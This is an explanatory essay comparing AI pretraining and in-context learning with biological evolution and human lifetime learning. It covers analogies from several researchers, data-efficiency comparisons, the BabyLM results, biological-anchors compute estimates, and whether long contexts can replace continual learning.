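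A further experiment found some similarity in how people and transformers applied the rule. People moved a small clear window across a blurred screen, which showed the researchers where they were looking. Those who had trained on varied pictures usually found the matching picture and then moved to the digit three places on. The transformers used an induction head, which also finds the match and links it to its digit. However, the transformers linked every picture in the ring to its digit at once, while people linked only the one they needed.

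The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw varied pictures first and repeated ones later applied the rule better than people trained in the opposite order, and they remembered the repeated pictures just as well. Transformers lost their first method while acquiring the second, whichever order they trained in. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield attribute this loss to catastrophic interference, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier.

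## Which process in an AI system corresponds to evolution

People who compare AI training with evolution disagree about which AI process corresponds to which biological one. At least three processes shape what an AI system can do: engineers design its architecture and training code, training sets its weights, and the trained model learns from its prompt. The table shows four ways of matching these processes to biology.

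| Correspondence | Engineers' design work | Training of the weights | Learning in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution | No counterpart | Evolution | Learning within a life |
| Training as lifetime learning | Not addressed | Lasting changes in the brain's connections | Working memory |
| Training as something in between | Not addressed | Between evolution and human learning | Between long-term and short-term learning |
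| Engineers in evolution's place | Evolution | Learning within a life | Part of how an adult thinks |

Comparing training to lifetime learning is compatible with comparing engineers to evolution, because in both comparisons training corresponds to what happens within a life. Both conflict with comparing training to evolution, where lifetime learning corresponds to learning from the prompt.

### Training as evolution

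In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman first describes how training a network differs from human learning. Training is a separate phase from use, it takes several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees, and training on one skill can wipe out another. Buckman argues that these differences disappear if we compare training with evolution, which is also slow, draws on the experience of countless ancestors and can lose earlier achievements. One reader gave the example of our ancestors losing the ability to breathe underwater. In-context learning then corresponds to human learning, since both pick up new skills quickly from a stream of experience.

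Buckman chose this pairing because it removes the contrasts, so the fact that it removes them is not independent evidence for it. He also mentions, as evidence against the pairing, that large language models have more weights than the human genome has letters, and that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby. Both facts suggest that training provides some of what people acquire by learning.

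Zador had already suggested that "supervised evolution" might be as accurate, or inaccurate, a name for network training as "supervised learning". He reasons that an animal gets most of the data behind its abilities from its genome and the rest from experience, while a network that starts from random weights has to get both from its training data. His view is therefore closer to treating training as something between evolution and learning than to Buckman's position.

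### Training as lifetime learning

In the meta-RL theory of the prefrontal cortex, the outer and inner learning loops both run within one lifetime. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, draw a similar comparison for transformers, matching weight changes to changes in synapses and in-context learning to the activity that holds information in working memory.

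Their evidence comes from how people learn categories. When a simple rule separates two categories, people learn better if they see all the examples of one before the other, but when there is no simple rule, they learn better from a mixed order. Russin and colleagues adapted this task for transformers, using 64 items that each combined two features. They showed a transformer 32 of the items with their categories and tested it on the rest.

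A transformer that started from random weights learned better from the mixed order whether or not there was a simple rule, because with separate blocks, training on the second category overwrote what it had learned about the first. Transformers that had first been trained on many categorisation tasks, until they could learn a new one in context, showed the human pattern. They learned better from separate blocks when there was a simple rule and from the mixed order when there wasn't.

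Blocks had an advantage partly because the researchers chose practice tasks that all had simple rules and presented their examples in blocks. The more interesting result is that one network could show both patterns. When in-context learning succeeds, the network makes few errors and its weights hardly change. When it fails, errors cause larger weight changes, and the network learns more slowly, in a way that benefits from mixing the examples.

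People show a related trade-off. When they learn something quickly in working memory, the brain's error signals are weaker and they retain less later. Similarly, the harder a task was for the network, the more likely the network was to remember it, according to Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025). But this trade-off requires weights that keep changing, and a language model's weights do not change in ordinary use.

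### Training as something in between

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, described pretraining as "somewhere between the process of humans learning and the process of human evolution" in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He said the same of reinforcement learning, and placed in-context learning "between long-term human learning and short-term human learning".

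Amodei's reason is that models learn from trillions of tokens, far more than anyone could read. But they start with random weights, whereas a baby's brain regions are already connected to particular inputs and outputs. Training therefore has to supply some of what evolution gave us. He imagines a spectrum that runs from evolution through long-term and short-term learning to immediate reactions, with the stages of AI falling between these points.

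This position fits the evidence easily, partly because it rules out so little. To test it, someone would have to specify where each process lies on the spectrum and how to measure that. Patel also challenged it by asking why, if slow training produces a fast learner, companies build so many reinforcement-learning exercises to teach models particular pieces of software. Amodei replied that the aim is a general ability, which comes from varied tasks just as it came from varied text in pretraining. His reply explains why variety helps, but not why a good in-context learner couldn't pick up the software on the job.

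### Engineers in evolution's place

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes compares the genome to the code that engineers write for training and running an AI system. Lifetime learning then corresponds to training, and an adult's thoughts and actions correspond to the trained system. Engineers play the role of evolution, although unlike natural selection they can plan ahead.

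Byrnes was predicting how people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. He argued that automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rely on a few simple principles, so he expected people to design them by hand, as they had designed all the well-known ones.

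In-context learning is a partial exception because engineers designed the transformer and gradient descent but did not write the induction heads or maze strategies that training produced. Byrnes acknowledged in an update that the language model GPT-3 could in a sense be called a learning algorithm, but he doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI.

Byrnes set three conditions for a good analogy with evolution. An automated outer process must find the inner one, the outer process must do most of the design work, and the inner process must then be able to run without it. Human lifetime learning fails the last condition because the brain keeps changing its connections as it thinks. But a language model with frozen weights arguably meets all three. By these criteria, evolution is a better analogy for today's language models than for the AGI that Byrnes expected.

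### Built-in knowledge and learning from experience

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). He meant that pretraining is a practical way to give a system built-in knowledge and abilities, since engineers cannot rerun evolution. But he is wary of comparing models with animals. Evolution gave zebras the ability to run within minutes of birth, whereas language models begin by imitating text that people put online, so he prefers to call the models ghosts.

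Patel objected that pretraining gives a model knowledge, while evolution gives animals a way to find it, because the genome is too small to list the brain's connections. Karpathy partly agreed, saying that during pretraining a model both picks up facts and develops circuits for abilities such as in-context learning.

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between learning a fact and acquiring a way to learn. A model memorising the date of a battle is like a person studying at school, while a model acquiring an induction head is more like a person inheriting a way to learn. In practice, the two are hard to separate. In the small transformers from the research on competing circuits, in-context learning and memorised answers used almost the same second layer.

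Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects the comparison between pretraining and lifetime learning. In another of Patel's interviews, *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that animals learn by acting and seeing what happens, and that nobody gives a squirrel examples of the right thing to do. Pretraining consists of such examples. Sutton also sees no need for a separate training phase, because an agent that learned continually would store what it learned directly in its weights.

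Patel replied that people learn a great deal from one another. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes so many steps that no one could work it out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but considered it a small addition to learning by trial and error. His objection applies less to reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives rewards, but that learning usually stops before people start using the model.

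### Comparing the processes feature by feature

The table compares pretraining and in-context learning with the two biological processes. The 140 GB figure is for a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights.

| Feature | Evolution | Human learning | Pretraining | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Parents' genomes | A brain that grew from a genome | Random weights and engineers' code | An exact copy of the trained weights |
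| What the next learner receives | A genome of at most 0.75 GB | What it picks up through teaching and imitation | All the weights, such as 140 GB | Nothing, unless someone saves the text |
| Feedback | Number of offspring | Rewards, surprises and advice | A separate correction for every weight | Whatever the prompt contains |
| What varies between tasks | Conditions faced by each generation | Places, people and problems | Documents | The task in each prompt |
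| Where the learning is stored | Genes | Neural connections and activity | Weights | Activations |
| How long it lasts | Until selection, mutation or drift changes it | From seconds to a lifetime | Until further training changes it | Until the context ends |
| Other learners' knowledge in the data | None directly | Some, through speech and example | Nearly all of it | Often |

Like evolution, pretraining draws on far more experience than one life contains and supplies the starting point for a faster learner. It also changes connections directly, as lifetime learning does. Its feedback differs from that of both processes because it provides a separate correction for every weight.

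The last row shows a large difference from evolution. Quintin Pope stresses in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that what an animal learns in its lifetime does not accumulate genetically from one generation to the next. If an animal learns that a red mushroom is poisonous, its offspring don't inherit that knowledge. A model can learn the same fact in pretraining from a single sentence, because someone has already learned it and written it down.

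Patel compared how much information a model stores per token in its weights and in its context. Llama 3, an open model from 2024, has a version with 70 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens:

weights: 70 billion × 16 bits / 15 trillion tokens = about 0.07 bits per token

context: about 320 kilobytes per token, or 35 million times as much

The context figure is the size of the keys and values the model keeps for each token so that later tokens can use them. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory.

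The ratio greatly overstates how much more the model learns from its context. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token can add at most 17 bits of new information. The rest of the 320 kilobytes comes from combining that token with earlier ones and with knowledge in the weights. Even so, 17 bits is more than 200 times the average space the weights have per training token, so the context still holds much more detail about each token than the weights do.

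### Shared structure and shared mechanism

Evolution and lifetime learning form an outer and an inner loop, as do pretraining and in-context learning. If the meta-RL theory is right, the brain also has both loops, with dopamine-driven plasticity as the outer loop and prefrontal activity as the inner one. Pretraining may therefore correspond in abstract structure to both evolution and lifetime learning, even if it works differently from either.

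The mechanisms are less alike, because a population finds the direction that improves fitness by trying many variants, whereas gradient descent calculates its direction from the network's errors. Still, Buckman makes a similar point to Grimmer, that under certain assumptions natural selection on average follows the slope of fitness, much as gradient descent follows the slope of the loss.

In-context learning also differs from synaptic plasticity in how long its changes last. A synapse strengthened during a conversation can stay stronger afterward, but the implied weight change that Dherin and colleagues describe disappears when the context is gone.

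Karpathy told Patel that in-context learning may run something like gradient descent inside the network, as researchers have found in small transformers. If so, the inner and outer loops of a language model would work in similar ways. That would make the model less like an animal, whose outer loop (natural selection) and inner loop (synaptic plasticity) are very different processes.

Because all these systems share a structure, the fast learner in each should do best on tasks like those that shaped it. Predictions about speed, memory or the amount of data also depend on each system's mechanisms.

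### A person with dense amnesia

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories, because the models lose everything they learn in context when the conversation ends. Similarly, a person with dense amnesia might learn a new card game during a conversation but remember nothing of it afterwards. This example is simplified, since real patients often retain new motor skills.

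The analogy between training and lifetime learning fits this case well. The trained weights correspond to what the person learned before the amnesia, and in-context learning corresponds to what they learn during the conversation. The mice that had practised odour reversals were similar, since they learned each reversal within a few trials but had forgotten it a day later.

The comparison also works with engineers in evolution's place, because the person with amnesia is then like a system whose training has stopped. Byrnes writes that a person's acquired knowledge and habits would be "like an amnesiac" without a learning process that keeps updating them. Karpathy suggests that people build up something like a context window during the day and move some of it into the brain's connections during sleep. He sees no equivalent step in language models, and no obvious counterpart to the hippocampus,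 a brain region where damage can cause this kind of amnesia.

The view that training corresponds to evolution fits this case less well. It pairs in-context learning with lifetime learning, yet this person can still learn within a conversation but can no longer build on it later. A defender could treat each conversation as a complete life, since no animal keeps its memories after death. That preserves the abstract structure, but each "life" is then very short and lacks consolidation, so nothing learned in one conversation can help in the next.

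Amodei's intermediate position also holds here. What a model learns in context can outlast a passing thought, but not the conversation.

### A species that copies adult brains

If every newborn bear received an exact copy of an adult's brain, a cub would know where to find salmon because the adult had learned it. Language models work somewhat like this, since every conversation starts from a copy of the same trained weights. Transfer learning also copies most or all of a network's connections, as Zador notes, whereas animals can pass on only what fits in the genome.

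Sutton told Patel that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, but a digital mind could learn once and its copies could start from what it learned.

The case undermines a central argument for comparing training to evolution, which is that training comes before the model's "life" and supplies its initial abilities. The cub also starts life with abilities from an earlier process, but that process was its parent's learning. Knowledge present at the start therefore need not have come from something like natural selection. The comparison holds only in the abstract sense that in both cases a slow process prepares a fast learner.

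Training can still be compared to lifetime learning if we allow a single learning history to produce many individuals. Byrnes's pairing also still holds. Training new weights from scratch is like raising a child, and copying the finished weights is an extra option that animals don't have.

The intermediate position fits especially well because the bears learn as individuals, but their knowledge accumulates over generations. Amodei similarly told Patel that training is like learning from more data than one human or model could encounter in a lifetime.

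The match with the bears is still incomplete, because a bear's discoveries would pass to its cubs automatically, while what a model learns in conversation affects later models only if developers train them on that conversation. Human culture lies between ordinary inheritance and inheritance in the imagined bears. A child can learn from a sentence what took someone else years to discover, but still has to learn the language and connect the sentence to other knowledge.

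### A million-token prompt

A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Amodei told Patel that this much text could amount to "days of human learning". He compared a new employee, who needs six months to understand a company's code, with a model, which can read the code in its prompt.

In-context learning resembles working memory in its mechanism, since changing activity carries the information in both. But calling it working memory is misleading here because it can hold much more. People can keep only a few unrelated items in mind at once. At Llama 3's rate of 320 kilobytes per token, the keys and values for a million tokens would take up 320 GB, more than twice as much as the model's weights, though Llama 3 cannot take prompts that long.

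The view that training corresponds to evolution fits this case better than the amnesia case, because the model can take in as much text as a person could study over several days. The intermediate position also fits, since in-context learning now has some of the capacity of long-term memory, though it is still not permanent. How strongly the case supports either view depends on whether the model can build new concepts from the prompt or mainly looks up details and applies concepts it already has.

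In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes proposes training a language model on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting textbooks on the subject in its prompt. The test is whether the model could solve difficult problems whose answers are not in the books and develop the ideas further. He predicts that it could not, although nobody had run the experiment when he proposed it.

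His argument depends on how a transformer processes text. While the model computes the next token, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The number of layers therefore limits how many new ideas can build on one another in a single pass. Eigenvectors, for example, make no sense to someone who doesn't yet understand matrix-vector multiplication. A person who studies for weeks can learn one idea, store it in the brain's connections and use it to understand the next.

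One commenter replied that a model can write down an intermediate conclusion and read it back, which returns the result to the first layer. The stored keys and values could then serve much the same purpose as updated weights. Byrnes answered that the notes only add to the text the model has to interpret, and that it must still interpret them in one pass with the same fixed weights.

The model reuses stored results from every layer for each new token, so Byrnes overstates his point when he describes it as looking at the whole prompt "with fresh eyes" each time. But depth is still limited, because results stored in the lower layers have gone through little processing. Notes would overcome this limit only if they explained a difficult idea in a form the lower layers could use quickly. The commenter thinks reinforcement learning might teach a model to write such notes, but agrees that current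 models are bad at this.

If a model passed the test, in-context learning would have done something that takes people weeks of study, which would strengthen the case for matching it with lifetime learning. If the model failed even with excellent textbooks and plenty of room for notes, Byrnes's pairing would look stronger, because the model, like the person with amnesia, could search its books but not learn to understand them.

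## What the analogy implies about how much data humans and models need

A language model trains on far more text than anyone could hear or read in a lifetime. One explanation is that people seem to need less data only because evolution did their pretraining. Amodei made a version of this argument in his interview with Patel, where he placed pretraining between evolution and human learning.

The argument works only if evolution extracted information from the experience of countless ancestors and passed it to newborns. That information must also speed up the learning in question, and it must make sense to count it as training data. If all of this holds, much of the human advantage in sample efficiency (how little data a learner needs to reach a given level) comes from leaving most of the human data out of the comparison.

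### Counting words, images and tokens

The psychologist Michael Frank estimates that children hear 100,000 to 1 million words a month, or at most about 30–40 million by age three (*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, 2026). *Reading Without a Reader* gives about 100 million words by age 13, with a range of 50–200 million. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) gives a wider range of 100 million to 1 billion, extrapolated from another study.

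*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) reports that large language models often train on 1–10 trillion words. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11.5 trillion words at 1.3 tokens per word. That is about 115,000 times the 100 million words a 13-year-old has encountered.

Children also see, hear and touch things. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated in 2006 that one human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. At 12 waking hours a day, two eyes would send about 10¹⁵ bits by age three. Llama 3's training tokens hold at most 17 bits each, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ bits in total, so by this measure a three-year-old has received about four times as much data as the model. But most of what the eyes send repeats what they sent a moment earlier. Children who are born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight cannot explain how children learn language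 from fewer words than models do.

To count ancestral data, Grimmer imagines parents passing language to children for 100,000 years. At 20,000 words a day, this comes to 730 billion words, more than the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

| What is counted | Human | Model | Which had less data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in one life, to age 13 | 100 million | 11.5 trillion (Llama 3) | Human, by a factor of 115,000 |
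| Words over 100,000 years | 730 billion | 230 billion (GPT-3) | Model, by a factor of 3 |
| Words over 100,000 years | 730 billion | 11.5 trillion (Llama 3) | Human, by a factor of 16 |
| Visual input to age three, against text | 10¹⁵ bits | At most 2.6 × 10¹⁴ bits (Llama 3) | Model, by a factor of 4 |
| Examples of a new task, after all earlier learning | Often a few | Often a few | Depends on the task |

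### What ancestral experience is worth

Grimmer's 100,000 years span about 4,000 generations. What an ancestor heard could affect the genome only by changing how many children that person had. At 10,000 bits per generation, the generous figure from MacKay's model, selection would have added 40 million bits, or about one bit for each day of talk. At 3 bits per generation, as in the example of Worden's limit, it would have added 12,000 bits, or about 250 words of plain text. Either total would have to cover the whole body as well as language.

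The 730 billion words are therefore not comparable to training tokens, since gradient descent learns from every token directly.

A bit in the genome can also be worth much more than a token, because it can affect how an animal learns from everything that happens to it. In the coin example, the settings a and b take only a few bits to write down, but they determined whether a learner needed four straight heads or 160 to reach the same forecast. Inherited bits can't be converted into training examples at a fixed rate, because the number of examples a prior saves depends on the task.

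If ancestral experience counts as human data, a fair comparison should count some of it as model data too. People with the same evolutionary history wrote nearly all of the model's training text, and other people designed the transformer after decades of failed experiments.

### Reading, chess and programming

Writing is about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read. Chess is about 1,500 years old, and computer programming has existed for only three or four generations. Natural selection has had little or no time to build in knowledge of any of them, so any help from evolution must come through more general abilities. For example, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has proposed that reading takes over parts of the visual system that evolved to recognise objects and faces.

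Much of the head start also transfers from learning earlier in the same life. A six-year-old learning to read can already speak the language, after hearing tens of millions of words. A student of programming already knows how to follow instructions and do arithmetic. A count of lifetime data should include the words and lessons behind these skills.

The remaining gap can be large, as it is in chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random weights and the rules, and trained on 44 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000, about 600 times fewer. Our ancestors did not play chess, so counting their experience would not add any games to the human total. The comparison is imperfect because AlphaZero became stronger than any human player, and people also learn from books and teachers.

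A defender of the argument can reply that evolution supplied a good general way of learning. This is plausible, since fruit flies bred to learn about orange and pineapple also learned better about apple and tomato. But this reply changes the argument's conclusion. If people learn programming from few examples because they inherited a better learning procedure, they really are more sample-efficient, and evolution explains why.

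The argument is more convincing against the claim that the data gap proves gradient descent is a poor learning method. A network with random weights starts without any equivalent of what humans gain from evolution and childhood. A fairer comparison for learning a new skill is between an adult and a pretrained model, which may also need only a few examples.

### Putting a prior into a network

Grimmer suggests using evolution-sized amounts of data in the outer loop so that the inner loop can learn from as little data as a child does. McCoy and Griffiths tried something similar on a small scale in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They used meta-learning only as a tool and did not claim that people acquired their biases this way.

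Their method has three steps:

1. Define a prior over artificial languages. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". Languages with shorter rules are more probable.
2. Draw thousands of languages from this prior.
3. Use MAML to find starting weights from which an LSTM can learn any of these languages from a few strings.

McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 languages not used in meta-training. A standard network needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian program that used the prior directly. The network with the distilled prior came close to the Bayesian program.

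The data savings on English were much smaller. The researchers trained both kinds of network on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, then measured their perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means, roughly, that a network is as uncertain as if there were 20 equally likely next words. The network with the prior scored 19.67 and the standard network 19.75. With half the text, they scored 22.7 and 23.4, respectively.

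Doubling the text lowered the standard network's perplexity from 23.4 to 19.75. If the decline is steady, the standard network would need roughly 13% more text to match the network with the prior at the halfway point, and roughly 2% more at the full amount. The prior helped more in some smaller networks trained on less text, lowering perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2 in one that had one thirty-second of the corpus. It also improved the handling of repeated structures, such as "the book on the chair in the room".

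#### What did the network inherit?

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, doubt that the network acquired a preference for simple rules. They found that meta-training on one well-chosen language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000. They argue that the network acquires mechanisms, such as a counter, that it can reuse in other languages. The benefit disappeared when they replaced the LSTM with a type of network that cannot count in this way.

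This is further evidence against measuring a prior by the amount of data behind it, because one language that requires counting can contribute as much as thousands that differ in less useful ways.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that MAML gives the network a good starting point but does nothing to keep it near that point. McCoy and Griffiths trained on each small set of strings for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues trained for longer, the network increasingly memorised the examples and made worse predictions about new strings, whereas a true Bayesian learner keeps using its prior however long the calculation runs.

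They also tested a language whose strings are some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 training strings, the network correctly predicted where a string should end only up to 38 As, while the Bayesian program had learned the rule for any number. The original score did not reveal this because it was based on only the 25 most frequent strings. Another comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, objects that the simulations do not show rapid learning of English. The small savings on English support that objection, but the experiments do show that an outer loop can greatly reduce the data needed for tasks like those it trained on.

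### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge restricts the data instead of adding a prior. Since 2023, this annual competition has asked researchers to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. In 2025 the organisers also limited repetition. Counting every repeat, models can now process at most 100 million words in the smaller track and 1 billion in the larger one (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

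The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, and the two sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical detail. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports best scores of 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%.

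GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, scored the 86% before the limit on repetition took effect. In 2025, no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the GPT-BERT baselines on language tasks. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on the 2026 leaderboard was 80.75% in early May.

Even so, these scores depend heavily on the training method, and for this kind of grammar, better engineering can replace a very large amount of text. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that Pythia-160M, a small model trained in the usual way, scored 74% after training on about 230 billion words. It may have reached that score much earlier, but models designed for small datasets scored higher with 10 million words.

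Other abilities are harder to get from so little data:

- **Rarer grammar.** Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on up to 50 million words scored barely above chance on forming questions. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing roughly that much.
- **World knowledge.** Feng and colleagues trained models on 2.8 million tokens of conversation recorded in 20 families. Scores on simple grammar reached 67%, but scores on everyday knowledge stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing. The best entry in the 100-million-word track reached 59.54% on the same knowledge test, according to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026).
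- **In-context learning.** Charpentier and colleagues found the datasets too small for robust in-context learning. They cite Olsson's finding that induction heads formed only after 2.5–5 billion tokens, about 19 to 38 times the words a child hears by age 13.

A child can learn from a few examples long before hearing a billion words, but an ordinary language model needs more than a childhood's worth of text to develop in-context learning. This difference is the best evidence here for comparing part of pretraining to evolution. However, small transformers develop in-context learning from much less data when researchers design the data to encourage it.

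Models trained on a child-sized number of words also learn under different conditions from children. They usually go through the same text several times, while a child hears each sentence once, in a setting that helps explain it. Bazin and colleagues find no consistent benefit from training models on speech addressed to children. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of such speech scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia.

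#### Children get better at learning words

If evolution mainly gave children knowledge, their advantage over a model should be greatest at the start. But Frank finds that children learn words slowly at first and then need fewer and fewer exposures. Using parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, he fitted a model that can be written as:

odds that a child says a word ∝ (age)^κ

If each month of experience counted equally, κ would be 1. The estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Between 20 and 22 months, a κ of 1 would raise the odds by 10%, while a κ of 10.6 raises them about 2.7-fold. GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had a κ of around 1, so they did not get better at learning words during training.

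The reports measure what children say, so some of the acceleration may come from better control of speech. Frank also suggests that memory and processing speed improve as the brain matures, and that children use the language they already know to work out new words. Evolution could be responsible for the timetable of maturation and for the ability to learn this way, but neither would be much like a store of ancestral text.

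### Evolution's computation as an upper bound

A related argument uses evolution to estimate how much computation AI needs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. It estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of its estimates added up the computation in all animals' nervous systems since neurons first evolved:

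10²⁵ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

Most of this total comes from vast numbers of tiny animals such as worms. The argument is that if blind selection produced human intelligence with that much computation, engineers should be able to do it with no more. Cotra treated the figure as a soft upper bound and gave it a 10% weight in the forecast.

The bound assumes that engineers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection, which seems likely since gradient descent can correct every weight. But it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Evolution may also have been lucky on Earth, since anyone making the estimate must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. Ancestral computation, like ancestral words, is also a poor measure of what selection learned, because nearly all of those 10⁴¹ operations kept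 animals alive rather than compared designs for brains.

For comparison, training takes about six operations per weight per token:

Llama 3: 6 × 70 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Even a training run 1,000 times larger would use less than a ten-trillionth of the evolutionary figure. Yet Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that AI was already writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, and he put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. AI progress has been consistent with the upper bound, but the bound is so high that it is almost no help in predicting when such systems will arrive.

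Cotra's report also included a much lower estimate, based on the roughly 10²⁴ operations one human brain performs from birth to about age 32. Training Llama 3 took six times as many operations, and the model still didn't match an adult's abilities, so one lifetime of computation was too little with the methods of 2024.

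## Whether learning in context can do the work of lifelong learning

People learn throughout their lives, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. If in-context learning is the model's version of lifetime learning, the fixed weights may not matter much, because a long enough context could hold everything the model needs to learn during use. Critics reply that animals also consolidate what they learn, turning quickly formed, temporary memories into lasting changes in the brain, and that models have no such step.

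### The argument for longer contexts

In his interview with Patel, Amodei argued that training already gives a model far broader knowledge than any one person has, and that in-context learning works somewhat like learning on the job, although he called it "a little weaker and a little short term". He thought the two together might be enough for his "country of geniuses", and he saw the obstacles to longer contexts as engineering problems. Anthropic was also working on models that keep learning after release, and he thought it had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two.

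Patel said his video editors need about six months to learn his tastes and his audience's. Language models did roughly a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but he had no way to coach them over time as he would an employee. Amodei replied that a more capable model could study past interviews, the edit history and online reactions, and ask questions.

Programming is an easier case. Patel suggested that models advanced quickly there because the code serves as a written memory, which most jobs lack. Amodei took this as support for his view, since a model can then read the code instead of spending months on the job. So they disagree partly about how much of a job anyone has written down. An editor's reasons for a cut may not be written anywhere, though a model could try to infer them from the versions before and after.

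Six months of experience would also need a very long context. Someone who read full-time for that long (about 1,040 hours at 250 words a minute) would take in about 21 million tokens. At Llama 3's rate of 320 kilobytes per token, their keys and values would occupy 6.7 terabytes. Amodei acknowledged that storing and moving this kind of data is difficult.

### The reply from consolidation

Byrnes and Sutton both think learning has to change the weights. Byrnes's reason is that a transformer's limited depth restricts how far new ideas can build on one another, while Sutton wants agents that never stop learning from what they do.

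*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of memory consolidation in the brain. Fragile new memories stabilise during or soon after learning. Later, especially during sleep, the hippocampus replays recent activity, which strengthens the memories and helps transfer them to the cortex. A transformer has no equivalent of either stage, because nothing in its context changes the weights of its MLP layers. Like others, Behrouz and colleagues compare this to amnesia.

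A computer can save a transcript of everything a model reads and does, which preserves details better than any brain. Any advantage of consolidation over saved text must therefore be in how well a learner can use the information later.

### Performance as the context fills

Patel pointed out that users report models getting worse at taking everything into account when contexts become very long. Amodei suggested that this can happen when a company trains a model on short contexts and then offers longer ones. Lange and Sprekeler's simulated agents similarly did worse when their lives were longer or shorter than those they had trained for. If this mismatch is the cause, training on longer contexts should help.

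The size of the decline depends on what the model has to find. Behrouz and colleagues trained a transformer on about 50 billion tokens, then tested whether it could find items hidden in long texts. When the text grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, the success rate fell only from 100% to 94% for a number, but from 78% to 41% for a long random identifier. On another test, which requires reasoning over long texts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The two GPT models are now old, and the small transformer was far from the best of its time, so these results illustrate the problem but don't show how severe it is in current systems.

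Lifelong learning also involves moving from one subject to another. In another experiment, Behrouz and colleagues taught models to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, into English. A model that relied on in-context learning could learn either language separately, but when it had to learn one after the other, its performance fell almost to what it could do from pretraining alone.

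### Learning from context and learning from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, storing the new information in its weights. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with in-context learning, using invented facts that could not have appeared in pretraining. They either put the facts in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, or fine-tuned the model on them. They then tested the model on conclusions that followed from the facts but were not stated in them.

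| Material | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 examples about fictional celebrities | Name the person from the description, after learning descriptions from names | Nearly perfect in context, near zero after fine-tuning |
| 100 comparisons of invented things, each in 10 examples | Reverse the comparison | Better in context, by a smaller margin |
| 69 pairs of statements | Draw the logical conclusion | Much better in context, though fine-tuning beat guessing |
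| 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories | Reverse or combine facts | Moderately better in context |

The celebrity test offered four names to choose from, so guessing would have scored about 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse than that because it always preferred names it had been trained to produce. Fine-tuning probably does worse than in-context learning here because it strengthens the prediction from a name to a description but not the reverse, while attention can find a description in the prompt and recover the name next to it.

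In-context learning had limits too. On the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly because the facts interfered with one another as the context grew. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made in-context learning much worse. A smaller version of the model sometimes did worse in context than after fine-tuning.

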